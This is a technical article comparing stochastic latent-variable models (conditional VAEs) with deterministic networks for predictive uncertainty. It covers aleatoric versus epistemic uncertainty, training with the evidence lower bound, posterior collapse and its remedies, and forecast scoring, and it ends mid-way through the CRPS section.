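# Predictive uncertainty and out-of-distribution behaviour: stochastic latent-variable models compared with deterministic networks

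## Point predictions, spreads and the two sources of uncertainty

Predictive uncertainty is uncertainty about a single prediction, meaning which outcomes are possible for a given input and how likely each one is. Average accuracy does not measure this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a patient, who cares how far to trust her own test result, not how often the test is right across all patients. Neural networks can express this uncertainty in several ways. One is to add randomness inside the network, so that repeated runs on the same input give different outputs. Another is to keep an ordinary network, which gives the same output every time, and either add an output for its expected error or run several such networks side by side. Choosing between these methods requires knowing what each one measures and whether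 that measure still holds on inputs unlike the training data.

### The basic terms

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the known outcomes, called targets. A formula called the loss measures how close they are. A deterministic network always gives the same output for the same input and weights.

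A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to all possible outcomes for one input. "70% rain, 30% dry" is a predictive distribution for tomorrow. For a quantity such as temperature, it is a curve instead of a list.

A latent variable, usually written z, is an unobserved value that the model draws at random and that changes its output. *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2018) describes a photograph with a patch of fur visible under a sofa. The picture doesn't show whether the fur belongs to a cat or a dog. A model can use z in place of the missing fact, so that one draw leads to "cat" and another to "dog". A stochastic latent-variable model is a network whose output depends on both the input and such a draw. The spread is how much its repeated predictions for one input differ, usually measured by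 the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Training data come from a particular source, such as certain cameras, roads and years. An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. For someone who learned to drive in a dry city, another dry street is in-distribution and black ice is OOD. Even rare OOD inputs can determine whether a system is safe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite an analysis that attributed the first fatal crash of a self-driving car, after 130 million miles of testing, to extremely rare circumstances.

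### Why squared error produces an average

Most networks that predict a number minimise squared error, the gap between output and target, squared and averaged over the examples. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, worked out where this leads when data are unlimited and the network is flexible enough to represent any function. The expected error splits into a sum:

½ ∫ [f(x) − ⟨t|x⟩]² p(x) dx + ½ ∫ [⟨t²|x⟩ − ⟨t|x⟩²] p(x) dx

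Here f(x) is the network's output, t is the target, ⟨t|x⟩ is the mean target for input x, and p(x) describes how often x occurs. Only the left-hand integral depends on the network, and it is zero when the output equals the mean target. The right-hand integral is the average variance of the targets around that mean and does not depend on the weights.

If the target for a given input is +1 half of the time and −1 the other half, a network that outputs a has an expected squared error of ½(a − 1)² + ½(a + 1)² = a² + 1. This is smallest at a = 0, a value the target never takes, and the remaining error of 1 is the variance of the targets. More data or a larger network would only bring the output closer to 0. The expected absolute error is 1 for every a from −1 to +1, so minimising it does not favour the two possible outcomes over the impossible values between them.

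The same effect is visible in video. Henaff, Zhao and LeCun (2017), in *Prediction Under Uncertainty with Error-Encoding Networks*, had networks predict the next four frames of the Atari game Breakout from the previous four. The deterministic network kept the static background sharp, but the paddle, which might move either way, grew more diffuse with every frame. Their proposed model also takes as input a latent variable (two numbers for this game) that encodes whatever a deterministic prediction got wrong. Each sampled value produced a well-defined paddle with a different movement. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the blur, because the deterministic network had twice as many feature maps as the latent-variable model.

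Now add a variance head to the network in the +1/−1 example. This is an extra output with which a deterministic network predicts the variance of its own error. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train such a network, with mean μ and variance σ², on the loss

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the target. Nobody has to supply the true variance. A large σ² shrinks the error term but raises the logarithm, so the loss is lowest when σ² matches the typical squared error. With μ = 0 and targets of ±1, the expected loss is ½ log σ² + 1/(2σ²), and its minimum is at σ² = 1. The network therefore outputs mean 0 and variance 1, and both numbers are correct. The bell curve that goes with them is still a poor picture of the target. It peaks at 0 and puts about 38% of its probability between −0.5 and +0.5,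 where no outcome ever falls.

A latent-variable model can do this exactly by drawing z from a standard normal distribution and outputting its sign, which gives +1 or −1, each about half of the time. Training a network to find such a rule from data requires a prior network, which proposes z from the input, and a posterior network, which uses both the input and the true output. The samples have mean 0 and variance 1, the same as the variance head gives, so z doesn't help someone who needs only a centre and a width. It helps when each sample has to be a possible outcome.

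### What a deterministic network can and cannot express

A deterministic network can predict a distribution as well as a single number, because "deterministic" means only that the same input always gives the same output. A classifier, for example, has one output per class, with a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Bishop showed that the conditional average of these targets is the probability of each class, so the averaging that spoils the +1/−1 prediction gives the correct answer for classification. If +1 and −1 are treated as two classes, an ordinary network outputs 50% for each, which fully describes the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

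A deterministic network can also predict a distribution with several peaks for a continuous target. Bishop's mixture density network outputs the weights, centres and widths of several bell curves, and two narrow curves at −1 and +1 would describe the example almost perfectly.

The difference between the two kinds of model matters most when an output has many parts that must fit together. Kohl and colleagues studied segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image. A standard network might give each pixel a 50% probability of being cat and 50% of being dog, which may be correct for each pixel. But if the labels of ten fur pixels are drawn independently, all ten agree only once in 512 draws on average. With thousands of pixels, the result is practically always a patchwork of both animals, because the probabilities for single pixels don't capture the fact that the pixels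 belong to one body. A latent-variable model draws z once and uses it for every pixel, so each sample is a whole cat or a whole dog.

Kohl and colleagues tested the idea on lung scans in which four radiologists had outlined possible lesions and often disagreed. With 4, 8 or 16 samples per scan, their latent-variable model matched the range of the radiologists' outlines better than dropout or an ensemble that used the same core network. What a plain deterministic network lacks, then, is a source of varied, complete predictions. (Models that build an output piece by piece, drawing each piece in the light of the earlier ones, get such predictions by another road. Language models work this way.)

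The probabilities a network outputs can be wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that a well-known image classifier misclassified, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty and the other as a stone wall with 88% certainty.

### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, comes from randomness or missing information in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data or a better fit would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili is as unsure of the answer as of the coin flip, but can look it up. They also borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who may be quite sure that the chance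 of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% based on so little data that the estimate is itself uncertain.

A single predictive distribution cannot show which source the uncertainty comes from. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain, the predicted probability of heads is ½ both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin about which nothing is known. Distinguishing the two cases requires information about how strongly the data support the ½, such as how much different models that fit the data disagree.

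In the +1/−1 example with plentiful data, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the training set instead held only three examples at that input, all three would have the same sign one time in four, and a variance head that fits them closely would predict a variance near zero. That error would be epistemic, and the predicted variance would not reflect it.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. If an unrecorded switch decides the sign of the output, recording the switch lets a model learn the part that had been "irreducible". Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. They add that the richer input usually raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit.

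"Reducible by more data" also needs a qualification, especially for unfamiliar inputs. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training example has input 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. The label at input 1 is a hidden bit, independent of the flips. More examples at input 0 leave the uncertainty about input 1 at one full bit, while a single observation at input 1 removes it. This uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than noise, yet more data from the training distribution does not reduce it. Young also shows that including a small fraction of examples from input 1 helps only slightly. If that fraction is one in a thousand, a data set much smaller than a thousand examples barely reduces the uncertainty.

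Researchers also agree less on the meaning of "epistemic" than its textbook definition suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has narrowed a coin down to two candidates, always heads or always tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining candidates, but close to zero if it means the number of candidates left. A third definition is based on how much training data lies near the input. A reported figure for epistemic uncertainty therefore means little without knowing which definition was used.

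### Other ways to get a spread

A network with a variance head computes the width of its prediction deterministically, as an extra output learned from its errors on the training data. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, treat this width as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty only, and find that it cannot identify out-of-distribution inputs on its own.

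A deep ensemble is a set of networks that differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five, each trained on the full data set, and average their predictive distributions. Each member is deterministic once trained. If the members use plain squared error, all five will output roughly 0 in the +1/−1 example and barely differ, so each member needs its own variance head.

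Monte Carlo dropout keeps one network and randomly switches off some of its units on each pass. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) justifies this by showing that training with dropout amounts to approximate inference about which models fit the data. The method takes little compute, but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that the share of units switched off controls both how strongly training guards against overfitting and how wide the spread of predictions is.

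A random-weight network, usually called a Bayesian neural network, has a probability distribution for every weight and draws a new set of weights for each prediction. Computing these distributions exactly is infeasible for all but the simplest networks, and a common approximation doubles the number of parameters. Gillis and Trappenberg report that these networks have consistently done worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks.

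The last three methods vary the model itself, so their spread is an attempt to capture epistemic uncertainty. A latent-variable model keeps the weights fixed and varies z, which learns during training to account for whatever the input leaves unexplained. The resulting spread seems aleatoric, though the division is less clean in practice. In a model with both kinds of uncertainty, a variance formula can separate their contributions.

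A method that does well at one use of uncertainty may not do well at another. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared methods on a large collection of everyday photographs. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at declining images it was likely to get wrong, but deep ensembles clearly beat it at flagging images from very different collections. Anyone who builds a model with a spread therefore has to check separately whether the spread is the right size on familiar data, so that 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, whether it responds to noisier data, and whether it widens on unfamiliar inputs, where the training examples did not determine its size.

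## Building and training a network that samples a latent variable

In the +1/−1 example, it was easy to write the right rule by hand, which was to draw z from a bell curve and output its sign. Learning such a rule from data is harder because the training examples contain inputs and outputs but no values of z. The standard solution is the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which Sohn, Yan and Lee introduced in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models* (2015). Kohl and colleagues' model of the lung scans is a CVAE.

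### Three networks and an integral

The prior network takes the input x and outputs a distribution for z, usually a separate bell curve for each dimension of z (a "diagonal Gaussian"). The decoder takes x and one value of z and outputs a prediction for y. The posterior network takes x and the true output y, and outputs a distribution for z that should cover the values that would account for this y. The model uses the posterior network only during training, because y is unknown at prediction time.

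The prior network and the decoder define the predictive distribution:

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x,z) p(z|x) dz

The integral averages the probability that the decoder gives to y over all z, weighting each z by how likely the prior network makes it. Training should raise this average for the outputs in the data. But the integral has no closed form because it contains a neural network, and summing over a grid is infeasible because ten points along each of 128 dimensions would require 10^128 evaluations for a single example.

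Averaging over random draws from the prior is possible but inefficient. Suppose y depends on twenty independent yes/no facts that x does not determine. A draw from the prior gets all twenty right about once in a million, and the other draws contribute almost nothing. Sohn and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with a CVAE that completed images of handwritten digits from one quadrant. They estimated the log-probability of the true completion with 10,000 draws from the prior per image, and the estimate was about 4.5 nats (units of the natural logarithm) worse than one from the same trained model using only 100 draws from the posterior network. *Variational inference for Monte Carlo objectives* (2016) attributes the weakness of older latent-variable models to the same cause. Their training drew z from the prior, which has no information about the observed output, so they needed a great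 many samples.

### The bound

The posterior network, written q(z|x,y), makes the problem manageable in three lines:

log p(y|x) = log ∫ q(z|x,y) · [p(y|x,z) p(z|x) / q(z|x,y)] dz

≥ ∫ q(z|x,y) · log [p(y|x,z) p(z|x) / q(z|x,y)] dz

= E_q[log p(y|x,z)] − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x))

The top line multiplies and divides by q, which leaves the value unchanged and turns the integral into an average over draws from q. The next line moves the logarithm inside the average. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, an average of logs never exceeds the log of the average (for the numbers 1 and 4, the average log is 0.69 and the log of the average is 0.92). The last line splits the result into a prediction term and a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The prediction term is the decoder's average log-probability for the true output when z comes from q. The divergence is zero when the posterior and prior are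 identical and grows as they differ more.

This quantity is the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the true log-probability. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) derives that the gap between the two equals the divergence between q and the true posterior, the distribution that Bayes' theorem gives for z once y is known.

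The +1/−1 example illustrates the bound. The true log-probability of seeing +1 is log ½, or −0.69. Given y = +1 and a decoder that outputs the sign of z, the true posterior is the right-hand half of the bell curve. With that posterior the decoder is always right, so the prediction term is 0. The divergence between half a bell curve and the whole one is log 2 = 0.69, so the bound is 0 − 0.69, which equals the true log-probability. This divergence is one bit, exactly the information about the sign that x doesn't contain. Giakoumoglou and colleagues prove the general result that the average divergence is an upper limit on the information z provides about y beyond what x already provides.

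For a numerical output, a common choice is a decoder that predicts a mean f(x,z) with a fixed noise variance s². The loss to minimise then becomes

(y − f(x,z))² / (2s²) + KL(q ‖ p)

up to a constant. This is squared error plus a charge for the information in z. Multiplying through by 2s² gives squared error plus β times the divergence, with β = 2s². So anyone who simply adds an unweighted divergence to squared error has, perhaps without noticing, assumed a noise variance of ½. That will matter below.

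### Sampling and the divergence formula

Training adjusts weights by computing how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and a random draw seems to break this calculation. The remedy, known as the reparameterisation trick, is to write the draw as

z = μ + σε

where μ and σ are outputs of the posterior network and ε comes from a standard normal distribution. The randomness now sits in ε, which no weight affects. If μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and the draw is ε = 0.8, then z = 1.4, and raising σ to 0.6 would move z to 1.48. The effect of μ and σ on z, and through z on the loss, is therefore ordinary calculus.

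The divergence between two diagonal Gaussians needs no sampling at all. For each dimension, with posterior mean and width μ_q and σ_q and prior mean and width μ_p and σ_p, it is

½ [ log(σ_p² / σ_q²) + (σ_q² + (μ_q − μ_p)²) / σ_p² − 1 ]

and the dimensions add up. Take a z with two dimensions and a prior with mean 0 and width 1 in both. In one dimension the posterior has mean 1 and width 0.5, which gives ½ [1.39 + 1.25 − 1] = 0.82. In the other the posterior is identical to the prior and contributes 0, so the total is 0.82 nats. Now let the prior network learn that for this x the likely values lie near 0.8, with width 0.6. The first dimension then costs only 0.09. Most of what the posterior network had to "pay for" was predictable from x.

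### What happens in training and what happens in prediction

One training step on an example (x, y) runs as follows.

1. The posterior network computes μ_q and σ_q from x and y, and the prior network computes μ_p and σ_p from x alone.
2. A draw of ε gives z = μ_q + σ_qε. One draw per example is often enough.
3. The decoder predicts y from x and z.
4. The loss adds the prediction error and the divergence, and a gradient step updates all three networks together.

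For prediction, the prior network computes μ_p and σ_p, and each z drawn from the distribution they define gives one sample of y. The posterior network is not used.

Sampling a latent variable makes a network moderately slower to train and run. In the paper's *Supplementary Material* (2015), Sohn and colleagues report that their segmentation network took 3.7 milliseconds per image for one prediction, compared with 2.3 for the plain network it extended, and that a training pass took about 2.6 times as long. Drawing fifty samples increases prediction time further, though only the parts of the network that depend on z need to run again.

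A weakness of this arrangement is that the decoder trains on values of z that carry information about y but must predict using values from the prior. Sohn and colleagues point out that reconstructing y with y as an input is easier than predicting it. The divergence term should close this gap, but they found that giving it extra weight did not help.

### Training without the posterior network

An obvious response is to drop the posterior network and draw z from the prior during training as well. Sohn and colleagues tried this under the name Gaussian stochastic neural network. On the digit images it did no better than a plain network:

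| Negative log-probability of the hidden part (lower is better) | One quadrant visible | Three quadrants visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain deterministic network | 99.75 | 25.99 |
| Random z, no posterior network | 99.82 | 26.29 |
| CVAE | 63.91 | 20.95 |

Whenever the loss is computed on one sample at a time, training gains nothing from varied outputs, because for a given x each value of z has some expected loss, and an average over several values can't be lower than the smallest of them. In the +1/−1 example, a model that correctly outputs +1 or −1 at random has an expected squared error of 2 (half of the time it is off by 2), while a constant 0 has an error of 1. *Generative-Discriminative Variational Model for Visual Recognition* (2017) raises the same concern, that sharing one network between prior and posterior could make z deterministic. The posterior network avoids this problem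 by letting z match the observed y, with the divergence added to the loss.

Whether this matters depends on the task. Sohn and colleagues tested segmentation on bird photographs, where the bird's outline is mostly clear from the picture. Their supplement reports an overlap between predicted and true outlines of 79.6% for the plain network and 82.9% for the CVAE. The same enlarged architecture with its noise set to zero scored 83.2%, so the improvement came from the architecture, not the randomness.

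The other way to do without a posterior network is to score several samples for the same x jointly. A suitable scoring rule, such as the CRPS (continuous ranked probability score), gets worse as the samples move away from the outcome but better as they move away from each other, so collapsing them onto one value no longer improves the score. Google DeepMind's weather model FGN is trained this way. Unlike training with the bound, this method uses z identically in training and prediction, and no divergence term pushes the network to ignore z. However, every training example needs at least two passes through the network, and the model gives no probability for an observed y. A score computed separately for each output number also doesn't measure whether the numbers in one sample fit together. The bound still seems the better choice when a z drawn from the prior would rarely produce an output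 near the true one, since the posterior network finds the relevant values of z directly.

Henaff and colleagues take a third approach with their Breakout model. They first train it without z, then continue training with its compressed error as z. The loss has no divergence term, but the small size of z, between 2 and 32 numbers for whole video frames, keeps it from copying the answer. For prediction, they store every z from the training set and pick one at random. This is easy to build, but the choice ignores x, so they may use a z from one scene in another where it doesn't make sense. They mention fitting a distribution for z given x as a possible refinement, which would amount to a prior network.

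### A fixed or an input-dependent prior

Many CVAEs drop the prior network and draw z from a standard normal distribution whatever the input, which simplifies the divergence formula to ½ (σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²) per dimension.

Several researchers argue against a fixed prior. *Conditional Flow Variational Autoencoders for Structured Sequence Prediction* (2019) calls it a very strong constraint to require the same distribution of z however complex the possible outputs are. Giakoumoglou and colleagues, whose image model S-JEPA predicts features of hidden image regions, write that a fixed prior can't express that one image is ambiguous and another is not. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because the decoder also takes x as an input and can magnify the effect of z for an ambiguous image and suppress it for a clear one. A fixed prior limits what the model can easily learn more than what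 it can represent.

The training argument for an input-dependent prior is sound, though. With a fixed prior, training can lower the divergence only by moving every posterior towards the same uninformative Gaussian. An input-dependent prior can move towards the posteriors instead, as in the numerical case above, where the divergence fell from 0.82 to 0.09. Giakoumoglou and colleagues show that, for a fixed posterior network, the best prior for x is the average of the posteriors over all the outputs that could follow x, and that a flexible enough prior reaches this average.

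A single bell curve may be a poor match for that average. Suppose that in the +1/−1 example the posterior network places z around +1.5 for one outcome and around −1.5 for the other, with width 0.5. The average has two humps, and the best-fitting single bell curve has mean 0 and width 1.58. About 25% of its draws land between −0.5 and +0.5, a region that held only 2% of the values the decoder saw in training, so the decoder's output there is unpredictable. *Conditional Flow Variational Autoencoders* addresses this with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that transforms a bell curve into a more complicated shape, but this makes the model larger.

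### One z, or many

The placement of z determines which parts of an output vary together. One z for the whole output suits cases where a single missing fact affects everything, as with the fur of the cat or dog. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) used one z per sentence to capture topic and style, and considered models with a separate z for every time step unsuitable for that. S-JEPA has one z per image, which Giakoumoglou and colleagues list as a limitation, since two hidden regions of one picture may be ambiguous for unrelated reasons.

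Sampling a new z at each time step suits processes in which unpredictable events keep occurring. Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe the recurrent state-space model of Hafner and colleagues, a model for planning, as the one most similar to their own. At each step, a prior predicts the next random state from the past, and the posterior used in training also takes in the new video frame. Each sampled state feeds into the next step, so each run produces one possible future, and uncertainty can build up over time.

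The finest-grained option is one z for every unit. In *Variational Distributional Neuron*, Ruffenach (2026) gives each unit its own one-number z with its own prior, posterior and divergence, which lets researchers measure and adjust uncertainty unit by unit. As σ goes to zero, the unit becomes an ordinary one. In *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026), Ruffenach put such units into a small language model and compared it with a deterministic twin on 2,000 examples. Perplexity (roughly, the number of next words the model is choosing between) was 198 with the variational units and 255 without them. The comparison is tiny for language models and doesn't separate the effect of randomness from the regularising effect of the extra loss terms. Per-unit latents also create more places where z can stop working, as some of the same experiments show.

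### How much randomness is enough

A person might expect that a network needs a lot of random parts to represent a complicated distribution. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, prove that it doesn't. For outputs with n dimensions, n random biases are enough. (A bias is a constant added to a unit's input, and a random bias is one drawn afresh for each prediction. It does the same job as a latent variable that feeds into that unit.)

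The proof combines two known results. By the noise outsourcing lemma, a random output Y that depends on X can always be written as Y = f(z, X), where z is Gaussian noise independent of X, so sampling from p(y|x) only requires learning f. By the universal approximation theorem, a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. A deterministic network that takes z as an additional input can therefore approximate f arbitrarily closely, and the distribution of its outputs can come arbitrarily close to the right one. In the simplest version, the network has a single hidden layer and takes x and z concatenated as input, which makes it a latent-variable model with a fixed prior.

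The theorem assumes that:

- the inputs lie in a bounded, closed region
- a continuous f exists for the distribution in question
- there are at least as many Gaussian noise variables as output dimensions
- the hidden layer may be as wide as necessary
- the noise enters before the last layer

The continuity condition strictly excludes the +1/−1 example, because the sign function jumps at zero. A steep continuous function such as tanh(100z) is close enough in practice, because only about 1.2% of its outputs fall between −0.9 and +0.9. This problem doesn't affect a classifier, since a single random draw from its output probabilities picks the class.

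The position of the noise matters as much as the amount. A network with Gaussian weights only in its last layer, a popular design, can only give a Gaussian output, which cannot have two peaks. Sharma and colleagues note that a layer of finite width in which every weight is random can destroy information about the input, so their construction keeps enough deterministic units for the input x to pass through intact.

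Practical models often use fewer noise variables than the theorem specifies. Sharma and colleagues say that a continuous f is then difficult, but not necessarily impossible, to obtain. Sohn and colleagues used 200 latent variables for up to 588 missing pixels. Handwritten digits presumably vary in far fewer than 588 independent ways, which would explain why 200 were enough.

None of this says that training will find the right network. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, and it gives no required width, no number of training examples and no guarantee for gradient descent. The plain and the random networks in the digit experiment above make the point, as the random one had the capacity to vary its outputs and training simply gave it no reason to. Nor does the theorem say anything useful about OOD inputs. Many different networks can fit the distribution equally well where there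 are training data, and they are free to disagree elsewhere. (Sharma and colleagues also tested partially random networks in practice, but those experiments concern random weights as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is a separate matter.)

### Posterior collapse

The most common way for a CVAE to fail is posterior collapse. The posterior network's distribution becomes identical to the prior for practically every example, so z carries no information about y and the decoder learns to ignore it. This can happen because ignoring z sometimes gives a lower loss. In the +1/−1 example, with a decoder of fixed noise variance s², the loss is 0.69 if z encodes the sign (0 for the error plus 0.69 for the divergence). If the decoder ignores z and outputs 0, the loss is 1/(2s²), which is 5 when s² = 0.1 but only 0.25 when s² = 2, lower than the loss from using z.

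Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive a threshold of this kind for the ordinary, unconditional autoencoder. Collapse sets in when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. In a CVAE, the relevant variance should be the variance that x leaves unexplained. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, prove for linear CVAEs that the correlation between input and output helps determine how many dimensions collapse. This makes the hidden assumption of s² = ½ dangerous. If someone scales the targets to variance 1 and x explains 90% of it, the remaining variance is 0.1, well below ½, and z may collapse even though the data are ambiguous.

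Collapse can also affect only some dimensions. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes how the divergence term pushes dimensions with a weak signal towards the prior width of 1, while those with a strong signal stay active.

A strong decoder makes this problem worse. Bowman and colleagues' decoder wrote each sentence word by word, with the previous words as input, and such a decoder can represent any distribution over sentences without z. In nearly all of their runs the divergence fell to zero. They explain this partly by what happens early in training, when z is mostly noise and the decoder learns to predict without it. After that, the posterior network receives almost no signal about how to make z useful, while the divergence term keeps pulling it to the prior, so the decoder continues to ignore z.

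When the latent variable has collapsed, the divergence on held-out data is close to zero, different draws of z give nearly identical predictions, and the best of many samples is no closer to the true output than a single one. Henaff and colleagues score the best of several samples because several outputs are possible, and even a good sample can lie far from the true one. If the model uses z, drawing more samples makes a close match more likely. Accuracy is not a reliable sign of collapse. In one run of Ruffenach's language model, the second layer of latents stayed active, with a divergence of 0.19. In another run, that layer's divergence dropped to 0.00002, but the perplexity was slightly better, at 112.4 against 114.1.

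A divergence near zero can also be correct, if x determines y. A decoder that generates text word by word still produces varied sentences after collapse. Collapse does the most damage in a model that relies on z for all the variety in its outputs, because the model then predicts a blurred average, as a plain squared-error network does.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Slow introduction of the divergence term.** Bowman and colleagues start with a weight of zero on the divergence and raise it gradually to 1, which gives the posterior network time to make z useful before the full penalty applies. The schedule itself needs tuning. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested S-JEPA on 100 classes of photographs and reached an accuracy of 63.9% when they raised the weight over the first 30% of training, 59.4% when they raised it over the whole run, and 54.9% when they applied it in full from the start.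 This accuracy measures the quality of the learned image features, so it is only indirect evidence about the spread. If Li and colleagues are right that collapse is often the true optimum of the loss, a schedule that ends at the full weight can't fully prevent it. Lowering s² would address the cause, and for a numerical output it is probably the first thing to check.

**A minimum information allowance.** The loss can use max(KL, λ) in place of KL, so that reducing the KL below λ nats doesn't lower the loss. Free bits does this for each dimension separately, and *Conditional Variational Autoencoder for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) does it for the total. λ is hard to choose, because z may have less than λ nats of useful information to carry. In S-JEPA, an allowance of 0.001 per dimension made little difference, and 0.1 cut the accuracy from 63.9% to 52.5%. Giakoumoglou and colleagues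 suggest that forcing more information into z only injects noise, because their predictor already gets a lot from x.

Bowman and colleagues weakened the decoder by randomly replacing some of the previous words with a placeholder, so that it had to rely on z. The translation model does the same to both the source and the target sentence, but leaves the words that go into its posterior network intact. In Bowman and colleagues' results on newspaper text, weakening the decoder made z matter more but made the model much worse. With the full decoder, the model scored a negative log-likelihood of 101 per sentence, of which the divergence made up only 2, while an ordinary language model without z scored 100. With no previous words at all, the divergence rose to 15 and the model scored 125, clearly better than the 135 of a language model that also had no previous words.

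**A permanently lower weight on the divergence** reduces the penalty for storing information in z, so the posteriors drift further from the prior. At prediction time the decoder then receives values of z unlike those it trained on, and a model that looks excellent in training can still produce poor samples. The translation model used a weight of 0.25 to produce its sample sentences.

Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, argue that such adjustments give an unsatisfactory trade-off between reconstruction and regularisation, and that methods which do guarantee an informative z restrict the network's architecture. They add a loss term that encourages different values of z to give different outputs. This rules out a z with no effect, but it can't ensure that the effect has the right size.

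## Computing the spread and checking its size

A trained latent-variable model gives one possible output for each value of z. The analyst still has to compute a mean, a width and an interval from a set of these outputs, then check the width against real outcomes. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the method that produces a predictive distribution and the measure that summarises it as separate choices, which is sensible because a good set of samples can still be summarised badly.

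### From draws to a predictive distribution

The procedure for one input x is short. Here σ² is the decoder's fixed noise variance, which appeared as s² in the training loss.

1. Process x once and keep the result.
2. Draw N values of z from the distribution that the prior network proposes.
3. Run the decoder N times, once for each z, to get predictions f₁ to f_N.
4. Compute their mean m = (1/N) Σ fᵢ and their variance v = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − m)².
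5. Add σ² to get the total variance V = v + σ².
6. For quantiles, add a random draw from a bell curve with variance σ² to each fᵢ, and sort the results.

Suppose four draws give 9, 10, 11 and 14, σ² = 1, and the outcome turns out to be 12. The mean of the draws is 11. The deviations are −2, −1, 0 and 3, and their squares sum to 14, so v = 14/4 = 3.5. Adding σ² gives a total variance of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.12.

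The last addition is easy to forget. For a given z, the decoder predicts only the centre of a bell curve, and the outcome falls somewhere around that centre. The variance of the draws measures how far apart the centres lie, and σ² measures how far outcomes stray from their own centre. Without σ² the standard deviation in the example would be 1.87, which is 12% too small. (If the decoder predicts a separate noise variance for each z, the average over the draws takes the place of σ².)

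Four draws are far too few in practice. Dividing by N = 4 makes the variance too small on average, because draws lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Dividing by 3 corrects this and raises the variance from 3.5 to 4.67, but with fifty draws the correction is only 2%. Random error from the limited number of draws matters more than this correction. For bell-shaped outputs, a standard deviation estimated from five draws is typically off by about 35%, and one from fifty draws by about 10%.

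Estimating quantiles takes even more draws. If the draws and the outcome come from the same distribution, the outcome is equally likely to take any rank among them, so it falls outside the range of N draws with probability 2/(N + 1). For four draws that is 40%. A 90% interval takes the range of 19 draws, and a 99% interval takes 199. Fitting a normal distribution needs fewer draws, and in the example it gives a 90% interval from 7.5 to 14.5, but the true distribution can have a very different shape, as in the +1/−1 example.

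### Scoring a forecast against an outcome

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the observed value. For a bell curve it is the loss that trains a variance head, plus a constant:

½ log(2πV) + (y − m)² / (2V)

which in the example is 1.67 + 0.11 = 1.78. The latent-variable model's own density isn't a single bell curve, though. It is an average of N narrow ones, each centred on one fᵢ with variance σ², and it gives an NLL of 2.42, because only one of the four centres lies close to 12. With so few draws this estimate is poor and, on average, too high.

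NLL penalises overconfidence much more than caution. If the errors have a variance of 4.5, a forecast variance nine times too small raises the expected score by 2.9, while one nine times too large raises it by only 0.65. A few confident misses can therefore decide a comparison, and a point forecast scores infinity unless it is exactly right. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* that an NLL means little on its own because it depends on the scale of the data.

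A better NLL doesn't guarantee better individual forecasts either. In *MitoWorld*, Long, Sun and colleagues (2026) predict how a single cell will look in the hours after an experimenter suppresses one of its genes. Training the model on mismatched pairs, where the later image showed a different cell of the same age and condition, improved the NLL slightly, from 1.344 to 1.334, but reduced the share of forecasts that matched the right cell best from 41% to 31%. Their explanation is that a broader predicted variance can make up for a worse prediction.

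The CRPS compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F(x), the probability of a value no greater than x, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

For N sampled outputs x₁ to x_N this becomes

(1/N) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2N²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

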